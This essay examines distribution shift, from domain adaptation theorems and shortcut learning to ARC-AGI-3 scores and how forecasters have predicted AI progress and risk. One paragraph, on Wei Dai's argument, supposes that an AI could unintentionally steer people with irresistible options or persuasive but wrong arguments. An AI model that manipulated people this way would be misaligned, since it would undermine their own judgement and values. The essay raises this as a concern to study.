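Distribution shift occurs when a predictor learns from data with one distribution, P<sub>old</sub>(x, y), and then makes predictions on data with another, P<sub>new</sub>(x, y), where x is the input and y is the outcome. In covariate shift, the frequency of each input, P(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, and P(x) may change too.

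Most terms in ecological rationality have a counterpart in machine learning. A heuristic corresponds to a predictor, an environment to a distribution, and a cue's validity to a learned association. The last match is loose, because validity depends on both factors. Like the accuracy of take-the-best, it can fall when the mix of cases changes, even if the better option in every pair stays the same. So a forecaster who sees a cue's validity fall can't tell from this alone which kind of shift has happened.

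Gigerenzer counts the reasoner's knowledge and goals as part of the environment, but a distribution over x and y leaves them out. The definition of distribution shift also assumes a fixed list of values for y, so it does not cover outcomes that nobody listed, such as a state takeover of both companies.

### A limit on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a predictor that learned in one domain can be expected to work in another. By a domain they mean a distribution of inputs together with the relation between inputs and outcomes. For yes-or-no predictions they proved that, for every predictor in a given class,

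error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½d + λ.

The divergence d measures how much the inputs differ between the old domain and the new one. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in the class, between how often the pair disagrees in the old domain and how often it disagrees in the new one. The joint error λ is the sum of the old-domain and new-domain errors for the single predictor that makes this sum smallest.

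Suppose a predictor is wrong 5% of the time in the old domain, d is 0.20 and λ is 0.02. Then its error in the new domain is at most

0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17.

To see why the bound holds with these numbers, suppose the best joint predictor is wrong 1% of the time in each domain. In the old domain, our predictor and the joint predictor can disagree on at most 6% of cases, since one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. In the new domain they disagree at most 10 percentage points more often, so on at most 16% of cases. Our predictor can be wrong only where it disagrees with the joint predictor or where the joint predictor is wrong, so its error in the new domain is at most 16% plus 1%, or 17%.

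Anyone with inputs from both domains can estimate d before seeing any outcomes from the new one, by mixing the inputs and training a classifier to tell which domain each came from. If the best classifier of the relevant kind is wrong 45% of the time, d is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.45) = 0.20. The full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error, which can be large. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and predictors of modest flexibility (a VC dimension of 10), the allowance is about 0.57 at 95% confidence. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding why predictors fail than for certifying a particular predictor.

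The joint error is harder to estimate, as the 28-pair example shows. With the old weights of 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best makes no errors. The new environment contains the same 28 pairs, so d is zero.

| New weights | Pairs whose correct answer changes | λ | New error of take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 0.29 | 29% |
| −4, 2, 1 | 16 | 0.57 | 57% |

If the correct answer to a pair changes between the two environments, every predictor will get that pair wrong in one of them. λ comes from these unavoidable errors. A forecaster who has not seen any outcomes has the same information in all three rows.

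A predictor's errors in the old and new domains must also add up to at least λ. If λ is 0.57, a predictor that is wrong 5% of the time in the old domain must be wrong at least 52% of the time in the new one. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) likewise says that if λ, the joint error, is too large, a classifier trained in the old domain can never be approximately correct in the new one. Later researchers proved many variants of the bound. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), these all seem to contain similar terms, and estimating the joint error term usually requires at least some outcomes from the new domain.

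### What no learner can guarantee

Under covariate shift, what people learned about the relation between inputs and outcomes is still true, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that this guarantees very little. The learner in the paper sees inputs and outcomes from the old domain, but only inputs from the new one. It can succeed if the inputs in the two domains are similar enough and the joint error is small enough. If only one of these conditions holds, no learning algorithm can guarantee success, even when the relation is the same in both domains.

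Their proof uses evenly spaced points on a line and predictors that output yes below some threshold and no above it. The old domain contains only the odd-numbered points, and the correct answer is always no. The new domain contains only the even-numbered points. A threshold rule can barely distinguish the two sets. Because no point occurs in both domains, the relation between points and answers counts as unchanged whatever the answers for the even points are. Those answers could therefore be all yes or all no, and the learner would receive the same data in either case. Whatever share of the even points it gets wrong in one case, it gets right in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more, however much data of the same kind it receives.

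In an unprecedented environment, most inputs are new. Even if the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, that fact may give no guidance, because nobody has observed the relation for those inputs.

Neighbouring points often have similar answers, but this is an assumption about the environment and needs its own support. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The paper also shows that inputs from the new domain are of some use even without their outcomes, since under certain conditions such inputs can make up most of the required sample.

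Common advice is to give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new ones. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues tested a formal version of this advice on two examples. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes except between 0.7 and 0.9. The best threshold rule answers yes below 0.7 and no above, which is wrong for the top tenth of the range. All the new inputs then fall in that top tenth. If the answer there is still yes, the old rule is always wrong, while a learner who concentrates on similar past cases is always right. If the answer there has switched to no, the results are reversed. The learner has seen nothing that distinguishes the two cases. Judging a forecaster by their record on only the most similar questions has the same problem, even when there are enough of those questions.

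Engineers have tried to avoid the problem by training a network to represent inputs so that the old and new domains look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple counterexample in which the two domains look identical once represented and the error in the old domain is low, but the predictor still fails in the new one.

### Trained models outside their training data

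Worst-case theorems don't show how often the bad cases occur. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand argued that they are common enough to cancel most of the advantage of complex classifiers. With loan data from the 1990s, a classification tree was at first more accurate than a simple linear rule, but its lead faded as the applicants changed. Hand reasoned that simple rules capture the large, lasting patterns, while the extra accuracy of complex ones comes from details that soon change. This is close to Gigerenzer's stable-world principle.

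Later work on image recognition supports part of Hand's argument. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), compared ordinary training with methods designed to cope with new domains, using collections that mixed, for example, photographs and sketches. When they tuned every method with equal care, ordinary training did about as well as the best of the others. But although the training procedure was simple, the predictors were large neural networks.

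The evidence gives less support to the idea that complex predictors lose their lead. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues tested a wide range of image models on familiar and shifted data. Accuracy usually fell on the shifted data, but the models that did better on familiar data generally did better on shifted data too, and the relationship was roughly linear. There were exceptions, including the detection of tumours in tissue from a new hospital. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that averages hide many more exceptions. Within standard tests, they found groups of images, sometimes more than half of the shifted set, on which the models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse.

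One would expect such reversals if models rely on shortcuts, features that predict the outcome in training for reasons that do not carry over to new settings. Robert Geirhos and colleagues, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more of it than others. In the terms of ecological rationality, the token was a valid cue in the training environment, so take-the-best would also have used it and might have consulted no other cue.

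### Games with unknown rules

Most of these experiments tested models that could not learn after training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a test that requires learning during the test itself. It consists of visual games without instructions, so players must work out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built the test, kept language and specialised knowledge out of it. People could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

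The scoring is stricter than these percentages suggest. According to *Schema* (2026), an agent's score on a completed level is the square of the ratio of human actions to its own, capped at 1.15, and later levels count for more. An agent that finished every level would score 25% if it took twice as many actions as a person, and 1% if it took ten times as many. A very low score can therefore mean either that a system failed to learn or that it learned too slowly.

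Scores rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That score would correspond to about 19% more actions than the human baseline if the model had finished every level at an even pace.

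A different test setup raises the scores much further. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that retains the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long. This tripled the score of the older GPT-5.6. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's setup, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

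Constantin's title credits the setup instead of the model. Simon's scissors metaphor suggests that performance depends on both, since the setup is part of the model's environment. The games were equally unfamiliar in both setups, so most of the 37 points that GPT-6 Astra lost on the standard setup must be due to something other than the novelty of the rules. The obvious candidate is how its memory was handled.

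How Astra played also matters to the case for explicit analysis. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize as saying that the model surpassed human performance on 96% of levels and built the most precise symbolic models of new environments that ARC Prize had seen. In one game, it wrote down the positions of the moving parts and what each control did. Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, is impressed, but says the key question is how robust this ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

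So AI systems can now reason well in at least some environments whose rules they have never seen, a claim that would have been hard to defend as recently as March. It is less clear how unprecedented these environments are. Each game is new, but all of them use a grid of the same size and draw on the same few basic concepts, and developers have 25 public games to practise on. A model can therefore know this kind of game well without having seen the particular game. The agent also sees the result of every action immediately and can make mistakes without much harm, while someone forecasting the effects of a new technology may wait years for one result.

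Results from the contest for smaller systems also suggest that learning during use matters. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles without interaction, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes systems that train on each puzzle as they encounter it and can outperform models that did all their learning beforehand. Such systems blur the line between training and use, on which the definition of distribution shift depends.

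### Easy questions in several versions

A model that handles unfamiliar games can still fail when an easy question changes slightly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks form 136 families of four, whose members differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each family is thus a small covariate shift, because the inputs change while the way to get the answer stays the same.

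The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

Much of this drop can be explained without distribution shift. Four independent attempts that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed only about 89% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence of a small, persistent error rate than of rules that break when the wording changes. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rate on ordinary easy questions is presumably lower, though even rare errors matter to someone who needs the right answer every time.

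Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *TuringSpace* (2026) finds a similar pattern in interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from machines. Perception errors caused 57.1% of the failures of leading models, most often because the models misjudged depth. Models also misread the results of their own actions, so feedback did not correct them. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153.

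These models seem to resemble the analyst who divided a budget correctly using a wrong survival estimate. Their reasoning is often sound, but they misread the situation at the start. People can easily miss this weakness because they find reading a picture much easier than discovering the rules of a game.

### When experience matches and when it does not

Psychologists have described the same kind of mismatch in human learning. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before predicting typhoid and spread the disease with his hands, so his predictions always came true and he learned the wrong lesson from plentiful feedback.

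Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the setting where people learn from the target setting, where they apply what they learned. The information in the two settings matches in a kind learning environment, apart from random error, and differs systematically in a wicked one. Their main example is a manager who uses a test score to predict how well job applicants will perform. The strongest candidates may stop applying without the manager noticing, which is covariate shift. Or he may give his hires excellent mentors, so that their performance reflects the mentoring as well as the ability the test measured. He may also never see how the rejected applicants would have done. As in the algebra of a moving truth, a larger sample doesn't necessarily help with a systematic mismatch.

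People tend to assume that the setting they learned in matches the one they now face. Hogarth and colleagues find this habit understandable because knowing the rough direction is often enough, it is unclear how to correct for evidence one has never seen, and doing so requires an awareness of their own thinking that people may lack. A changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons.

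They also call a kind environment a necessary condition for accurate judgement. Taken strictly, this is too strong, since take-the-best lost only one pair when the weights changed to 4, 3, 2. A mismatch matters only if it affects a method's answers.

In one common mismatch, the target lies outside the range people have experienced. *Ways to learn from experience* (Trippas and Pachur, 2019) compares two ways of learning in this situation. In a rule-based strategy, people estimate how much each cue adds and sum the contributions. People using an exemplar-based strategy instead remember past objects and predict the average of their values, giving more weight to objects more similar to the target.

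Their example has sixteen objects with four cues, each present or absent. In a linear environment, the cues add 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to an object's value. Suppose someone has seen only the nine objects worth 0.5 or less and then meets the object with all four cues. The rule-based strategy correctly predicts 1.0. The exemplar-based strategy averages the values of objects already seen, so it cannot predict more than 0.5.

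In the nonlinear environment, values rise at first and then fall as cues are added. The same nine objects have values from 0 to 1, and the object with all four cues is worth only 0.16. An ordinary regression on those nine objects predicts about 2.1 for it. The exemplar-based strategy is also wrong, but it cannot predict a value above 1. Extrapolating therefore helps greatly if the relation continues, but causes the largest errors if it does not. Neither strategy indicates which case applies.

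People do extrapolate. In experiments published in 1997, Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel found that participants who had learned a function extended it beyond the trained range in roughly straight lines, even when the function curved. Someone who extrapolates this way about a technology whose progress is speeding up will underestimate its future progress.

### Whether human values would hold

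In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the computer engineer Wei Dai suggests that distribution shift can affect values as well as predictions. Dai notes that machine-learning systems tend to have trouble with it and sees no reason to expect human values to be exempt. People acquired their values in a narrow range of circumstances. Even an AI that tried to help them could give them so much power, or put them in such strange situations, that their values no longer applied or gave essentially random answers. It could also, without intending harm, find options that people cannot resist or arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

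Dai's case rests on an analogy, but the problem has precedents. For most of history, breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped at nearly the same time, so people did not have to decide which of them determined whether someone was alive. In the twentieth century, mechanical ventilators made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Familiar convictions about killing and letting die did not clearly settle what doctors should do for these patients.

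The analogy in one way makes the human problem look easier than it is. A forecaster who misjudges a new environment will eventually see an outcome and can correct the mistake, but no comparable outcome reveals that someone's values have gone wrong. The bound on error requires correct answers in the new domain, because λ cannot be defined without them. If there are correct answers about what to value in a radically new situation, there is no agreed way to observe them. If there are none, it is unclear what would count as an error, and the worry must be about something else, perhaps that people will choose things they would have rejected after more thought.

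In another way it may be too harsh. When ventilators appeared, people argued for years rather than answering at random, and many countries adopted brain death as a legal criterion. The criterion is still controversial, but people reached it by reflecting, and a fixed classifier has no comparable process. Dai's concern is then partly about speed, because this reflection took years for one medical device, and transformative AI could raise many such questions at once.

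### How far the theorems apply to people

The formal theory fixes the inputs, the possible outcomes and the class of predictors in advance, so it leaves out people's ability to invent concepts, such as brain death, that divide cases in a new way. A new concept may lower the joint error by making available a predictor that works in both domains. But people can also invent a bad concept, and in a new environment they may have little evidence that it is bad.

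People can also ask questions. In the example of odd and even points, the learner never sees an answer for any even point, but someone who could ask about one would know which of the two worlds was real. This is a large advantage over the learner in the theorem, but not over current AI systems, which also experiment when they play an unfamiliar game. The advantage also depends on having narrowed the possibilities to two and on somebody being able to answer, and nobody can look up how a society with transformative AI will work.

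Causal knowledge can partly replace the missing outcomes. A radiologist who knows that metal tokens do not cause pneumonia can reject that cue before seeing any X-rays from a new hospital. *The roots of rationality* cites a theorem that an agent can cope well with many different changes only if it has picked up a roughly correct picture of what causes what, even if that picture is never made explicit. This qualifies the claim that λ cannot be known without new outcomes. People who understand why the old relation held may have good reasons for an estimate, as long as the same causes still operate.

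Another difference is that people can change the environment to suit their methods. They could follow Gigerenzer's advice to make the world more predictable for AI, or adopt a rule limiting how fast a new technology may spread. People can also change the environment unintentionally. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) applies bounds like Ben-David and colleagues' to the shift that occurs when people respond to a model's use. If a bank starts to favour applicants with several credit cards, more people will get several, and having them will become a weaker sign of creditworthiness. Forecasts about AI may have a similar effect if governments and firms act on them.

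The theorems make no assumption about what the learner is made of, so a person who sees only the odd points is in the same position as a machine, however clever the person is. But people cannot calculate the bound for their own reasoning, because nobody agrees on what their training distribution was. For someone judging a new AI system, it might be the few AI systems that person has used, a lifetime of experience with technology, everything they have read about history, or the conditions in which human brains evolved. Each choice gives a different old error and a different divergence, which is the reference-class problem again. Machines were clearly different in 2010, when a spam filter learned from one known collection of emails. The difference is less clear for models that learned from much of the internet, since even their developers often can't say whether a question is new to the model.

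## How familiar rules of judgement have fared on AI so far

People judging the future of AI may not know which of their experiences prepared them for it, but most use a few familiar rules. Each rule comes from an environment where it worked.

| Rule | Where it has worked | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expect little change | Most news, over months or a few years | Next year's AI will be much like this year's |
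| Start from past technologies | Electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread | AI will take decades to change the economy |
| Extend the trend | Quantities whose causes persist, such as computing power per dollar | Progress will continue at its recent pace |
| Defer to experts | Fields such as weather forecasting, where experts soon find out whether they were right | AI researchers know best what comes next |
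| Distrust dramatic claims | Press releases and advertising | Most bold forecasts about AI are hype |

The history of AI gives people good reason to distrust predictions of human-level AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, notes that the field's founders soon began promising human-level AI within a few decades. Later predictions have tended to put it about 25 years from whenever they were made. People who dismissed these predictions have been right about every one whose deadline has passed.

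### Right 99.9% of the time

A rule with a perfect record so far may still be worth very little. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) describes a security guard at a pillow shop who ignores every noise because he assumes it is the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be right just as often, because he gives the same answer whatever he hears.

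Suppose robbers cause one in 1,000 of the noises a guard hears, and the wind causes the rest. Over 100,000 noises, a guard who always blames the wind is right 99,900 times and misses all 100 robberies. A second guard goes to look, and is right 99% of the time whether the cause is wind or robbers. This guard catches 99 robberies but raises 999 false alarms. By accuracy, the usual criterion in ecological rationality, the first guard is better, at 99.9% against 99%. But the first guard gives the same answer whether or not there are robbers, so the answer carries no information. An alarm from the second guard raises the chance of a robbery from 0.1% to 9%.

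Alexander's futurist, like the first guard, predicts that nothing will change whenever someone forecasts upheaval. *Rock is Strong*, a reply to the essay, objects that this futurist would not win a forecasting contest, because the first real upheaval would ruin his score. Whether it would depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so it cannot exceed 1. Someone who gives 0% to 1,000 upheavals, one of which happens, averages 0.001, close to the perfect score of 0. A logarithmic score has no such limit, and the same forecaster would receive an infinite penalty.

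The reply also defends the rock as a starting point. A guard who normally assumes a noise is the wind will still react to the sound of things being smashed, and a good forecaster can use "nothing ever changes" as a reminder not to get carried away. How well distrust works depends on the kind of claim. Distrusting claims about perpetual motion machines is always right, because the machines are physically impossible, but distrusting claims that are merely strange is wrong much more often.

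Alexander argues that deferring to experts is less reliable when they all use the same rule of thumb, because their agreement looks like independent confirmation but is only one rule repeated. In his essay's example, some of a queen's advisers study a volcano's lava while others secretly consult a rock that always denies an eruption. If all ten advisers have consulted the rock, their unanimous forecast is no more reliable than the rock's.

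### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded how careful people judged AI before the outcomes were known. It ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters chosen for their past accuracy and 89 experts, forecast developments in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known by mid-2025.

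The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group of forecasters gave to the results AI systems actually reached.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
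| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off. Yet across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The climate questions help to explain this, because experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32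 million and experts 0.60 million. Similarly, in the algebra of a moving truth, a fixed bias helped or hurt depending on which way the truth moved.

Simple rules did well on the tournament's questions overall. Individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. On the AI results, "no change" would have been even further off than the forecasters, assuming they expected at least some improvement, so its success must have come from the other questions.

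AI experts are also not always better than other forecasters at predicting AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which professional forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. In a follow-up for 2023, the forecasters underestimated progress again, and experts underestimated it even more.

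### Later panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger and more regular source of forecasts. The panel, known as LEAP, collects monthly predictions from 339 experts and also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. One of its questions is about the "time horizon", a measure of ability used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR rates a software task by how long a human expert needs for it, and a model's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it succeeds at 80% of the time.

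Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere with what had happened by October 2026. Todd is a member of the panel and included some of his own forecasts, which were higher than most on the two benchmarks in the table.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
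| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

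The largest error, in the last row, came from people who had published at the field's top conferences. They expected AI to need about thirty years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and it needed less than two. LEAP's experts were closer but still too cautious. According to Bazir, they gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2030. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's forecast was dramatic, but it did not contradict any known law, as a claim of perpetual motion would.

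Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect progress too soon, and only slightly. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. This is a problem for the rule of distrusting dramatic claims, which applies especially to people who profit from excitement, as company leaders do. However, Todd chose these comparisons after the outcomes were known and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the selection may favour the view that progress is fast.

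Other forecasts were too high. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a rapid path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario's forecast was 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey predicted a year-end score of 88%, and the actual score was 81%.

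Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none.

Experts have also revised their long-range forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It leaves open whether this reflects real progress or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The habit cannot explain why the distance shrank from 43 years to 24, but it would produce a forecast like the new one, since 24 years is within its range. Asking the same people repeatedly should help distinguish the two explanations, and LEAP has begun to do this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*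 describes how panellists revisited a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040.

### Extending the trend

Time horizons are the best-known trend in AI ability. If the horizon starts at H<sub>0</sub> and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H = H<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>t/d</sup>.

A small error in the doubling time, d, soon becomes a large error in the projected horizon. A doubling time of 5.5 months multiplies the horizon by 4.5 in one year and by 93 in three, while a doubling time of 4 months multiplies it by 8 and by 512. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a still lower figure of roughly 3.5 months for the doubling time of the 50% horizon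 during 2025.

People who extend a trend therefore have to decide which part of it to extend. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether growth would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older rate. Many of Todd's forecasts assumed a rate between the two, and they were too low because the faster growth continued. This is the same problem as choosing how many recent days to count when dry weather may give way to rain.

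Forecasters who follow AI closely have revised their expectations in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to about 15%. The next year, new models repeatedly exceeded expectations published on the same blog. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a forecaster who now works at METR describes making predictions for 2026 on 14 January and finding them much too conservative a month later.

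Despite these reversals, extending the horizon trend worked better than most alternatives. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as the central path in their April 2025 model. It had grown only 0.66 times as fast as an erroneous, steeper curve in a graph they had also published.

The scale used to extrapolate a trend matters too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an example in which scores on one test rose only from 0% to 5% between 2020 and 2024, so many people expected real progress to be years away. Adding the same number of points each year leads to this prediction. But Todd points out that when ability grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that seems stuck near zero may be growing as fast as one that is visibly climbing.

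Converting a time horizon into a date for some event in the world is harder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) want to predict when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. They consider it unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would. If some finite horizon is enough, tripling the requirement from one year to three adds only about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the current pace. The doubt about whether any finite horizon is enough is much more serious, because extending the curve cannot resolve it. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to the event they want to predict.

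The trend also has causes that may change. Redwood Research expected growth in computing power to slow towards the end of the decade, which would flatten the curve. It also thought that improvement might accelerate as AI systems became more general. Someone who knows only the curve cannot tell which effect will be larger.

### One surprise counted many times

The forecasting record contains many questions, but few are independent of each other. This matters when comparing the groups in the 2022 tournament. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and the four AI results as independent, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' forecasts a chance of about 1 in 500. The results would then favour the experts by 65 to 1.

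But the four results were not independent. The same improvement in language models raised them all, so a forecaster who missed one was likely to miss the rest. If all four depended entirely on that improvement, the chance of all four occurring could be as high as the smallest of their individual chances, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

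More questions of the same kind would not help much. If the errors on n questions are equally variable and any two have correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.8, four questions count as 1.18 independent ones and forty count as 1.24. The true correlation is unknown, but benchmark scores, time horizons and AI revenue all rise when models improve. The forecasts from 2021 to 2026 are good evidence that people underestimated AI during one period of rapid progress. They are weak evidence about how the same people, or the same rules, would handle a slowdown or a different kind of change.

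### Why this does not settle who is right about risk

Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about catastrophic risks than about most short-term developments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the tournament's median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median estimates were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

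The experts' forecasts were closer on the benchmarks, but the tournament gives little support for inferring that they are right about the danger. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The people who worried most and least about AI had also given similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators, so their disagreement mostly had another source.

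A forecast of extinction from AI combines a judgement about what AI will be able to do with one about what would happen then. When asked to suppose that AGI or something similar arrives by 2070, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI, but only to about 1%. That is a third of what the experts estimated without this assumption. Superforecasters who admit that they underestimated AI can therefore keep most of their disagreement with the experts.

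Whether people who underestimated AI progress should keep their low estimates of extinction risk depends on their reasons. Those who considered the risk low because they expected AI to stay weak for a long time have lost that reason, but those who thought it would be extremely difficult to kill people in the remotest places still have theirs. If both judgements came from a general distrust of dramatic claims, its failure on capabilities is also a reason to trust the risk estimate less, though it doesn't show how much higher, if at all, the estimate should be.

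The experts' figures also have problems. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also change the estimates. When researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the estimated risk of extinction fell by about six orders of magnitude. Specialists are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody has measured how much less.

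### Whether past technologies are still a guide

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society changes. If AI finds promising drugs much faster, for example, patients will still have to wait years for clinical trials unless someone reforms how trials work. Comparisons with electricity or the internet therefore remain useful, because those technologies also had to wait for factories, laws and working habits to change.

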